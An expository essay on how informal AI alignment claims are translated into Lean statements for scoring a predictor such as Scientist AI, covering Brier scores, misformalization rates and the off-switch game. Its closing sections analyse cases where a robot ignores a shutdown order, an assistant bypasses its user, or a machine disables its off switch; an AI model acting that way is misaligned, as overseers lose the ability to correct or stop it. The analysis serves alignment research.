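# The gap between informal alignment claims and the formal statements on which a predictor is scored

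## From an informal claim to a scored credence

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and an alignment scheme is a proposed method for doing this. In debate, a much-studied scheme, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The hope is that honesty is the best way to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) states this hope as a requirement on the game, namely that when both debaters play their best responses, both are honest.

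It is hard to establish by trial whether a scheme has such a property, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently later, and the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. An alternative is to ask a predictor, a system that returns a probability for a statement. If someone asks whether a scheme will keep a system honest and the predictor returns 0.85, they need to know how far to trust that number. They could judge a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about 85 percent of the days for which the forecast was 85 percent. But claims about honesty rarely have an outcome that everybody accepts, so there is no such record for them. One solution is to translate the claim into a mathematical statement, which a proof or disproof can settle, and to keep the record on statements of that kind. However, that record covers only the predictor's performance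 on mathematical statements, not on informal claims like the one the person asked about.

### Scientist AI

A detailed proposal for such a predictor is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing with LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divided the system into a world model, which generates theories that might explain the observed data and weights them by probability, and an inference machine, which turns the weighted theories into probabilities for answers to questions. In the version that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Predictor takes a query (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a statement and *x* the context to assume, and returns a number *Q*(*y* | *x*). Training pushes that number toward the Bayesian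 posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

which is the probability of *y* that results from updating an initial distribution $P_0$ over ways the world might be on a fixed dataset $D_n$ of *n* observations. The statement may be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, provided that it is either true or false.

The designers want the Predictor to be non-agentic, meaning that it forecasts events without trying to bring any of them about. Bengio (2025), in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared it to the laws of physics, which have no preference among states of the world. The designers therefore train it only on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries. Labels in the data distinguish "X" from "someone wrote X". Direct measurements, outputs of executed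 computations and proven statements are labeled as facts, while most other text is labeled as a record that some source made a claim. A user can then ask how likely X is, rather than what a person would say about X.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an outside comparison of alignment approaches, describes such a system as both a guardrail on AI agents, however they are built, and a way to speed up safety research. For research, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want it to help human scientists find out whether and how anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe. An untrusted agent would be a poor adviser on that question because it might propose code with back doors that its users cannot detect.

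So far the case for trusting the Predictor is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state their accuracy claims for the limit of ever more data and computation, and they give requirements for labeling the data but no finished algorithm. Bengio's claim in the talk that one can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence holds in the same limit. Any predictor trained in practice will fall short of that limit by an unknown amount, and a scored record of its past credences is an obvious way to estimate the shortfall. The design restricts how that record can be used. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing among trained versions by their errors after deployment, because that would let training favor answers for their effects.

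### Credences and scores

A credence is the probability a predictor gives to a statement being true. This is slightly odd for a mathematical statement, because no chance is involved. An ideal reasoner gives the statement probability 1 if the axioms and definitions imply it, and 0 if they imply its negation. Bengio and colleagues therefore attribute the Predictor's remaining uncertainty about deducible statements to limited computation. In their example, a good proof sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would. A credence of 0.7 in an unproved theorem is perhaps best read as a frequency, meaning that about seven in ten of the statements given 0.7 at the same level of effort should turn out true.

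A predictor is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability *p*, a fraction *p* turn out true. A statement's resolution is the event that settles it, normally a checked proof (outcome 1) or a checked disproof (outcome 0). Some statements never resolve, because nobody finds a proof or disproof or because the axioms don't decide them, and these are left out of the record. The record therefore over-represents statements that current provers can settle, and the open questions in alignment may well be of a different kind.

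To turn a record into one number takes a scoring rule. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between credences and outcomes,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in statement *i*, $o_i$ its outcome and *N* the number of resolved statements. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Suppose a predictor gives credences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to three formal statements about debate, and provers then establish the first and refute the other two.

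| Statement | Credence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The predictor's Brier score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Nearly all of its penalty comes from the second statement.

The Brier score belongs to the proper scoring rules. These, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) explains, encourage forecasters to report probabilities truthfully, because the true probabilities earn the best expected score. The reason takes one line of algebra. If a statement is true with probability *p* and the predictor states *q*, the expected penalty is

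$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on *q*. The second is zero only when *q* = *p*. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives this second term as the divergence function of the Brier score. Reporting a credence above or below *p* by some amount therefore worsens the expected score by the square of that amount.

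A well-calibrated predictor can still have a poor Brier score. *Calibeating* (2022) splits the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, both computed by grouping statements by the credence they received. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each credence and the share of true statements in its group, and the refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split to every proper scoring rule. If half the statements are true, a predictor that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true statements from false ones, so its calibration score is 0 and its refinement score is 0.25. A predictor that gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one is somewhat underconfident, with a calibration score of 0.01, but it separates the statements perfectly,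 so its refinement score is 0.

A predictor's score also depends on the mix of questions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes a finer decomposition of the score, with an uncertainty term that measures how difficult the forecasting problem is in general. If 95 percent of the statements in a set are true, a predictor that answers 0.95 every time earns a Brier score of 0.0475, even if it cannot tell which ones are true.

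### What a proof in Lean settles

A resolution is only useful if people agree that the proof is correct. Lean, a proof assistant, combines a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs with software that checks them. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean to verify part of a cryptographic system, explains that a small program, the kernel, checks the steps of each proof against the axioms and rules of the logic. The tools that help users find proofs are large and complicated, but nobody has to trust them, since the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it. Lean's reference manual likewise says that a bug in a tactic, a command that constructs proofs automatically, does not threaten the soundness of the system. *What is the kernel?* says that the kernel is kept small and separate to make it trustworthy. Users usually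 build on Mathlib, a large communal library of formalized mathematics.

The guarantee covers the formal statement and goes no further. Avigad and colleagues illustrate this with the commutative law,

`∀ x y, mul x y = mul y x`.

If the definition of `mul` describes addition by mistake, the kernel will still accept a valid proof about `mul`, but the proof will show nothing about multiplication.

Lean's manual likewise separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and it describes increasingly strict checks of the proof. The everyday check confirms that the kernel accepted the proof. Another lists the axioms behind the proof, which exposes any gap filled with the placeholder `sorry`. The strictest uses a tool called comparator and guards against proofs that may be intended to mislead, among which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone writes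 the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. The manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that remain after this check.

Formal statements about alignment schemes already exist. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyzes a form of debate mathematically, and a companion project, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, proves the correctness of its main protocol in Lean, mostly as a way to learn Lean, according to the paper. The theory represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers queries, and the Lean code counts each participant's queries separately. The formal version draws its random numbers differently from the protocol in the paper and has different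 constants. According to the paper, readers who are unsure which constants to trust should use the formalized ones. A predictor that had given this theorem a probability of 0.8 before the proof would have received a penalty of 0.04. Lean's kernel does not check whether a tired human judge behaves like the oracle.

Most claims about alignment would need more groundwork than this. A LessWrong user writing as "lunatic at large" reported in an undated shortform post that Mathlib contained almost no game theory. If so, anyone formalizing a claim about the equilibria of a debate also has to write many of the definitions, and each of them can go wrong in the way that `mul` did.

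### The five steps and the inference back

The route from a question to a score runs as follows.

1. Someone states an informal claim, *I*, in ordinary or semi-technical language, such as "debate keeps the system honest".
2. A person or an AI system translates *I* into a formal statement, *F*. When an AI system does it, the step is called autoformalization.
3. The predictor returns a number, *p*, which counts as its credence in *F*.
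4. A checked proof or disproof resolves *F* and fixes the outcome at 1 or 0.
5. A scoring rule compares *p* with the outcome, and the results are averaged over many statements.

The sixth step is the inference from *F* back to *I*. The person who asked about debate uses the credence and the predictor's record to form a belief about debate. No score measures this step directly, because scoring it would require an outcome for *I*, and *F* was written because *I* has none. The predictor with a Brier score of 0.18 would keep that score even if its three formal statements turned out to have little to do with honesty.

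A formal statement *F* is faithful if it means what the author of the informal claim *I* intended. A misformalization is a statement that is valid in its formal language but unfaithful. Inferring a credence in *I* from a credence in *F* depends on the mismatch probability, which is the probability that *F* and *I* differ in truth value. A misformalization does not always produce a mismatch, because an unfaithful *F* may happen to be true when *I* is true.

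Recent work on debate shows how easily a mismatch could arise. In prover-estimator debate, one debater breaks an answer into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the theory of that protocol supports honesty on all but a small fraction of questions, whereas the paper's own protocol makes honesty the best policy on each individual question. The phrase "keeps the system honest" fits both results. If the translator writes down the weaker property and the person asking meant the stronger one, *F* can be true and *I* false, and a proof of *F* will not reveal the mismatch.

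### What the predictor gets to read

The effect of a bad translation on the score depends on what the predictor reads before it answers.

In the formal-only set-up, the predictor reads only *F*. Its credence and the outcome then concern the same statement, so the score measures skill at judging formal statements. A mistranslated *F* is still a mathematical statement with a definite answer, so the translator's mistake does not count against the predictor. The person who asked is responsible for working out what the credence in *F* implies about *I*.

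The informal-only set-up has the advantage of showing the predictor *I*, the question that someone cares about, but an unseen *F* decides the outcome. A proper score therefore rewards the right probability for *F* as the translator happened to write it. Suppose the right probability for *I* is 0.95, and one translation in five, whether or not *I* is true, drops a condition and so makes *F* false. *F* is then true with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A predictor that answers 0.95 has an expected squared-error penalty that is higher than necessary by (0.95 − 0.76)², or about 0.036. A predictor that has learned the translator's habits answers 0.76 and is perfectly calibrated on the outcomes, but anyone who takes 0.76 for the probability that debate keeps the system honest is too pessimistic by 0.19. If the translator's mistakes tended to make *F* trivially true, they would be too optimistic instead.

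In the paired set-up, the predictor reads both the informal claim *I* and the formal statement *F*. A query of LawZero's form treats everything in the context *x* as true, so the context should record that someone offered *F* as a translation of *I*, without asserting *I* itself. The predictor can then give one credence for *F*, another for *I*, and a third for the two having the same truth value. A predictor that lets the informal wording influence its reading of a flawed *F* will lose points, which usefully discourages that mistake. But only the credence in *F* is ever checked against an outcome. A strong record there shows skill at judging mathematics, but cannot show whether that skill extends to judging what a person meant by "honest". This is also why LawZero needs separate assumptions about meaning for the natural-language statements its Predictor handles.

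## How translation into a formal language goes wrong, and how often

Anyone who uses a credence in a formal statement *F* to form a belief about the informal claim *I* needs some idea of how often such a translation changes the meaning. The evidence comes from mathematics, where thousands of statements exist in both forms and experts can compare them.

### Where errors enter

Mathematicians and programmers contribute to a public repository of Lean statements hosted by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the repository, reports that it has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, and that contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations. The paper sorts these errors by where they entered. In translation-level errors, the translator mistranslated informal text that was accurate and explicit. In underspecified-level errors, the informal text was accurate but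 left something out. In source-level errors, the informal text did not express what its author meant.

| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Repaired cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses an expression in a way the translator did not expect | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | Lean represents a type or an operation in a way the translator did not expect | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The translator picks a wrong quantifier or connective, or drops a hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
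| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on something that experts fill in for themselves | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as later texts repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

Syntactic errors can be as small as a misplaced bracket. One problem asks whether the upper limit of *f*(*n*)/*n* is infinite. The translator closed a bracket after "= ∞" instead of before it, so Lean took the limit of a sequence of truth values rather than of the ratios. Semantic errors are harder to see, because the Lean text may look like the informal text. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

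Three of the repaired errors are simple enough to follow without any Lean.

The first concerns polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. The translator defined this as having an odd coefficient of *x*^*i* for every natural number *i*. But a polynomial in Lean has a coefficient for every *i*, and those above the degree are zero, which is even. The example therefore fails at *i* = 3, and no polynomial satisfies the definition. The repaired definition requires odd coefficients only up to the degree.

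Another faulty translation, of the definition of polynomial growth, excluded every infinite group. The growth function of a group counts the elements that can be reached by combining at most *n* generators, and the group has polynomial growth if some bound *C* · *n*^*d* holds for every *n* ≥ 1. For example, the integers with steps of +1 and −1 have polynomial growth, because one can reach 2*n* + 1 integers from zero in at most *n* steps, and this is at most 3*n* when *n* ≥ 1. The translator required the bound to hold at *n* = 0 as well, where the count is 1 but *C* · 0^*d* is 0 for every positive *d*. Lean sets 0⁰ to 1, so the bound can still hold if *d* = 0, but it is then a constant, which only finite groups can satisfy.

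The last example involves an unstated convention. A problem on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 elements, and asks whether some number from one plus some number from the other must be composite. Green left readers to understand that *N* is sufficiently large, but the translator wrote the problem for every *N* from 1 upward. At *N* = 1 both sets can only be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. The answer to the formal version is therefore "no", for a reason unrelated to Green's problem.

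Lean accepted all three versions because they are well formed.

The 291 cases are errors that somebody noticed and repaired, so dividing them by 7,559 would not give an error rate. The sample is also skewed toward errors that make a statement easy to prove or disprove, because the maintainers regularly run automated provers on the repository and a surprisingly easy result draws their attention. A mistranslation that leaves the problem as hard as before is more likely to go unnoticed. *Formal Conjectures* ranks source errors as the hardest to fix for a Lean expert who does not know the subject, so these may also be undercounted. Only 16 of the 291 repairs were at the source level, but this is weak evidence that sources are reliable.

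### How often translations are unfaithful

An error rate requires a sample that someone has checked in full. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those that are not open problems. Half were solved research problems, 34 were tests of definitions, 9 were supporting facts about new definitions and 7 came from textbooks. Past repairs, manual checks and checks with language models together turned up 14 unfaithful statements:

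- 7 had a minor shift in meaning that left a valid problem, at least as hard as the intended one.
- 4 were unprovable as stated.
- 3 were weaker than the intended claim.

The paper treats its 14 percent error rate as a lower bound. The rate is probably higher for the kind of statement that matters here, because 43 of the 100 statements were tests and supporting facts, which tend to be simple. If all 14 errors were among the other 57, their error rate would be about 25 percent. The statements had already passed a review by people who knew both Lean and the subject.

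On the other hand, an unfaithful statement need not be a mismatch. The repository states solved problems in the form that is true, and a weakened version of a true statement is still true, so only the four unprovable statements in this sample clearly changed their truth value. An open conjecture, however, may be false while its weakened version is true.

Translations by AI systems without human review have had higher error rates. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compares how often translations compile with how often they are faithful. A statement compiles if Lean can parse it and every operation in it applies to objects of the right kind. An agent running on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks. It could request drafts, search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, and 87.2 percent of its translations compiled. Two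 language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded those translations for faithfulness. A translation counted as faithful if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10, and 57.7 percent of the 227 statements had a translation that met this standard.

The judges may have caused some of that 29.5-point gap by rejecting faithful translations, so three human reviewers read all 67 rejected translations. A majority confirmed 54 as real errors, which account for 23.8 of the points, and considered the other 13 faithful. An expert also checked 70 accepted translations and found 3 wrong. If the same share of all 131 accepted translations is wrong, about 60 of the 198 that compiled, or 30 percent, were unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues also flagged 18 of the 227 textbook statements, or 8 percent, as either false as written or missing context lost during extraction.

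Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, found a similar pattern across the 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. With one attempt per exercise, GPT-5 produced a file that compiled for 44.1 percent. A coding agent that used the same model and retried after each error message reached 95.5 percent. But a language model judge rated 51.2 percent of the agent's files as faithful, against 45.1 percent for the single attempts, and the share it rated vacuous rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. Nobody had calibrated this judge against experts, so the levels are uncertain. The comparison between the two systems is more informative, and it suggests that retrying improves compilation far more than faithfulness.

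A high compilation rate is poor evidence of faithfulness. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that also passed the faithfulness test rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the test therefore rose from 9 to 76. One way to get rid of an error message is to change the claim, and the goal of compiling does not penalize that.

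Newer models seem to do much better on textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt and no tools. The models produced translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations for 83.3 percent of the statements from each model. A further review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. Those 4 errors amount to 0.5 percent of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations and 1.4 percent of Opus 5.5's.

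The true rates could be considerably higher. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own work, and both models may have been trained on these public textbooks. On translations that humans had labeled, the same review procedure missed about one error in six. Even so, the best current models plausibly make few translation errors when the source is a clear statement in familiar mathematics.

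In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8 percent, of the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. The entries were reference translations that researchers could compare with the output of AI systems. People still quote this older figure, but it describes one dataset before Poiroux and colleagues published a corrected version, not the current state of the field.

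### What an error does to a proof and to a disproof

A maintainer can use an error's type to identify where it came from, but someone who wants to draw a conclusion about *I* needs to know how *F* and *I* are logically related.

| Relation of *F* to *I* | A proof of *F* | A disproof of *F* |
|---|---|---|
| *F* is stronger | establishes *I* | leaves *I* open |
| *F* is weaker | leaves *I* open | refutes *I* |
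| *F* is vacuous | is usually easy to find and leaves *I* open | cannot exist, if Lean's logic is consistent |
| *F* is unrelated | leaves *I* open | leaves *I* open |

*F* is stronger than *I* if the truth of *F* would guarantee the truth of *I* but not the other way round. This often happens because the translator drops a hypothesis. One of the textbook statements in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is that a nonempty set of *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The assumption that the matrices have inverses is implicit in the source. Mathlib, however, assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so *F* is false although *I*, as mathematicians would read it, is true. The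 three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, so even people comparing both texts can disagree about the source's unstated assumptions.

*F* is weaker than *I* if the translator adds a hypothesis or weakens the conclusion. A proof of *F* may then cover only part of *I*, although reading the proof sometimes shows whether it covers the rest. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version of Erdős problem 124 at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof that Boris Alexeev obtained with the AI system Aristotle did not use it.

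*F* is vacuous if no object satisfies its hypotheses or if its conclusion always holds. It is then true whether or not *I* is true. For example, no polynomial satisfies the faulty definition of odd coefficients, so under that definition any claim that begins "every polynomial with odd coefficients" is true.

But under the same faulty definition, a claim of the form "some polynomial with odd coefficients has this property" is false. So whether a mistake in a definition makes *F* too strong or too weak depends on where in the statement the definition appears.

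In another case from Zhang and colleagues, the agent translated a theorem in complex analysis. The theorem says that a function has a logarithm if it is never zero and sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent wrote the loop condition so that every function satisfies it, which made the formal statement too strong instead of vacuous. It claims that every function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane without the origin.

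*F* and *I* are unrelated if neither implies the other, typically because *F* is about the wrong object. The clearest error the review found in Claude Opus 5.5's translations was in a statement meant to count the different group structures on a set of *n* elements. Lean filled in a default multiplication each time two structures were compared, so the count was always 1. Proving or disproving that statement would give no information about the number of groups.

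The audit of 100 statements found two kinds of serious error. A proof could mislead if the statement is one of the three that were weakened, while a disproof or a long series of failed proof attempts could mislead if it is one of the four that are unprovable.

### When the source does not settle the meaning

In most of these cases the intended meaning was clear once someone looked closely. It was not clear for Erdős problem 728, which *Formal Conjectures* counts as its single mathematical error. Paul Erdős and his coauthors had asked how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. In the version that the repository first formalized, the question was whether, for all positive numbers *ε* and *C*, some *a* and *b* greater than *εn* satisfy this and also

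$$a + b > n + C \log n.$$

Read literally, the question is trivial. If *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *n* = 1, then 2! · 3! = 12 divides 1! · 4! = 24, and the inequality becomes 5 > 1 for every *C* because log 1 = 0. These values work for *ε* below 2, and larger consecutive values of *a* and *b* work for larger *ε*. The repaired version restricts the question to small *ε* and also requires *a* + *b* < *n* + *C*′ log *n* for any given *C*′ > *C*.

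*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof of a version of the problem that Erdős may not have intended. Kevin Barreto announced the proof on January 4, 2026, after Aristotle had produced it from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Because the wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague, participants in its forum discussed which version was intended and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified as the intended one, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on January 6. The theorem gives infinitely many examples in which *a* and *b* both lie between *εn* and (1 − *ε*)*n*, and *a* + *b* − *n* lies between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*, for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ and 0 < *ε* < 1/2.

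A more careful translator could not have prevented this, because the text did not contain the missing conditions. Those conditions came from people who understood the problem well enough to recognize an answer that missed the point. Formalization did at least expose the omission, and it has improved other sources in the same way. After several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978, its informal statement gained hypotheses it had lacked.

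### Subjects with and without ready definitions

The risk of misformalization also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) argues that it is fairly low for a benchmark of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so their Lean versions do not rest on long chains of definitions. An AI agent translated the conjectures into Lean. A human reviewed the 44 that an earlier AI system had resolved and found no misformalization.

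Finding no misformalized conjectures among the 44 is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 6 or 7 percent. But Adamczewski expects misformalized conjectures to be easier to resolve than faithful ones. If he is right, they should be over-represented among the 44, which makes their absence more reassuring. He did not check the rest and thinks at least some of them are probably misformalized.

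The situation is different where Mathlib lacks the definitions that a statement needs. For 60 exercises in Lee and colleagues' algebra textbook, no model produced a statement that compiled, and 39 of these were in the advanced chapters 10 to 18. When a definition was missing, the models guessed at names that Lean did not recognize. Some of the gaps are more basic. For example, a few exercises are about constructing a regular 17-sided polygon with straightedge and compass, and stating them in Lean requires first defining such a construction.

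*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence on earlier definitions on a larger scale. It collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and recorded which concepts each one uses, which concepts those use, and so on. These chains averaged about 6 steps in books on set theory and logic and about 50 in books on Lie algebras or quantum groups. The best open-weight model tested produced faithful translations that compiled for 9.8 percent of the statements and 16.7 percent of the definitions. On roughly 700 items with the deepest chains, the best result was 2.6 percent.

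The models were not the strongest available, and the automated judge of faithfulness agreed with human labels only 75 to 80 percent of the time, so today's best systems might score much higher. The decline with depth is more likely to persist, because a statement can be faithful only if the definitions it depends on are also right.

A missing definition is fairly harmless if it leads to an error message, but more dangerous if the translator writes a new one that compiles and is slightly wrong, as happened with polynomial growth. *Formal Conjectures* has 251 files of definitions and supporting results that Mathlib lacks, and its contributors write test lemmas to catch such mistakes.

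### What to expect of alignment claims

All of these rates come from mathematics, so applying them to alignment is an inference. There are good reasons to expect informal claims about alignment schemes to be harder to translate than most of the statements above.

First, alignment claims need more new definitions. Even doubly-efficient debate, which already existed as mathematics on paper, needed new definitions for its oracle and query counts. A claim that debate keeps a system honest needs definitions of honesty, the judge and a best response. If a claim rests on five new definitions, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Errors would also cluster, because a mistake in the definition of honesty affects every statement that uses it.

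The mix of errors will probably differ too. Implicit conventions and source errors made up 13 percent of the repairs in Formal Conjectures. Number theorists broadly agree on when "for sufficiently large *N*" can be left unstated, but alignment researchers have fewer such conventions. The claim "Debate keeps the system honest" does not specify which questions it covers, how capable the debaters are or how often the judge may err. If newer models keep making fewer errors at the translation level, a growing share of the remaining errors will come from vague or incomplete sources, and better knowledge of Lean does little to fix those errors.

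Such errors may also be harder to notice. The faulty version of Erdős problem 728 had an easy solution, and some people knew why the problem was interesting. A formal statement about debate with a slightly wrong definition of honesty could be difficult to prove and still look like a reasonable result. The 14 percent from the Formal Conjectures audit is therefore probably a low estimate for informal claims about alignment.

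These reasons apply much less to alignment results that already exist as theorems. A published theorem about a debate protocol, with its assumptions written out, is more like a textbook statement, and a current model may well translate it faithfully. But someone who asks whether debate keeps a system honest is usually not asking about a particular theorem, so the translator has to choose which one to write down.

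## One claim about a safety scheme, several formal statements

Even a translator who makes no mistakes has to choose among readings of an informal claim, and some reasonable translations may be true while others are false.

### The off-switch game

Take the claim "a machine unsure of our preferences will let us switch it off". It answers the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled a possible remedy as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and wants to maximize the action's value to the human, but it does not know what that value is. It moves first and has three options:

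- It can act at once, which bypasses the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A human who knows the action's value and never errs will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference of 1 is the expected harm she prevents.

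Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9(1-e)(10) + 0.1\,e\,(-10) = 9 - 10e.$$

Deferring is worth less than 8 once *e* exceeds 0.1. If the human errs one time in five, it is worth only 7, and a robot that cares only about her interests will bypass her.

The informal claim does not mention human error, so a translator could write either of these statements:

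- **Perfect human.** Whatever the robot believes about the action's value, deferring to a human who never errs is at least as good as its other options.
- **Any human.** Whatever the robot believes and whatever the human's error rate, deferring is at least as good as its other options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the perfect-human statement, but the robot above with *e* = 0.2 is a counterexample to the any-human statement. Lean would accept a proof of the first and a disproof of the second, and neither translator would have made a technical mistake.

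Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that the result depends on the human. They also studied a human who errs more often when less is at stake. This human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more erratic choices. In the example, *e* = 0.1 corresponds to a *β* of about 4.6. They pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The any-human statement is false, and arguably nobody should want it to be true.

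### What the machine is unsure of and what the human knows

The word "unsure" is ambiguous too. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a robot that is unsure of the human's preferences and ignores her anyway. The human has one of two kinds of preferences, and the robot correctly gives each a probability of one half. A risky path is worth +2 to her under one kind and −50 under the other, while a safe path is worth 1 under both. But with probability 0.1, a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the risky path at +2 or +54. The faulty robot does not know which kind of preferences the human has, but thinks the risky path is better either way.

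Putting an off switch on the risky path does not help. The robot assumes that the human gives a random instruction in less than 1 percent of cases, so it can dismiss an order to shut down as random. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and the risky path is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9, but this fails if the robot finds a profitable route around the switch.

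Carey attributes this to the earlier theorems' assumption that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's preferences. The off-switch game shows the same thing more simply. If the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +5 or +10, then acting at once and deferring to a perfect human both have an expected value of 7.5. The robot is unsure of her preferences but gains nothing by deferring, and if she has any chance of making a mistake, deferring is worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem gives the robot a definite reason to defer only if it thinks the action might be harmful and might be beneficial. "Unsure of our preferences" could mean this specific kind of uncertainty or any uncertainty at all.

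"A human who never errs" is also ambiguous. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the machine different information. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

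| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives them an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass the user even though she makes the best possible use of what she knows.

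A human who "never errs" may be one who makes the best choice given her information, or one whose choice always turns out best. The two are equivalent in the original game because the human knows the action's value. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the machine knows nothing relevant that the human does not. When the machine does know something relevant that the human does not, giving the human more information, or the machine less, can reduce deference under the optimal policy. A translator therefore cannot assume that giving the human more information always makes the scheme safer.

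In the original game, the human's choice is also the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, run a test that reveals the action's value without reducing the payoff, and then decide whether to act. In the first example, this option would be worth 9, more than deferring to any human with an error rate above zero.

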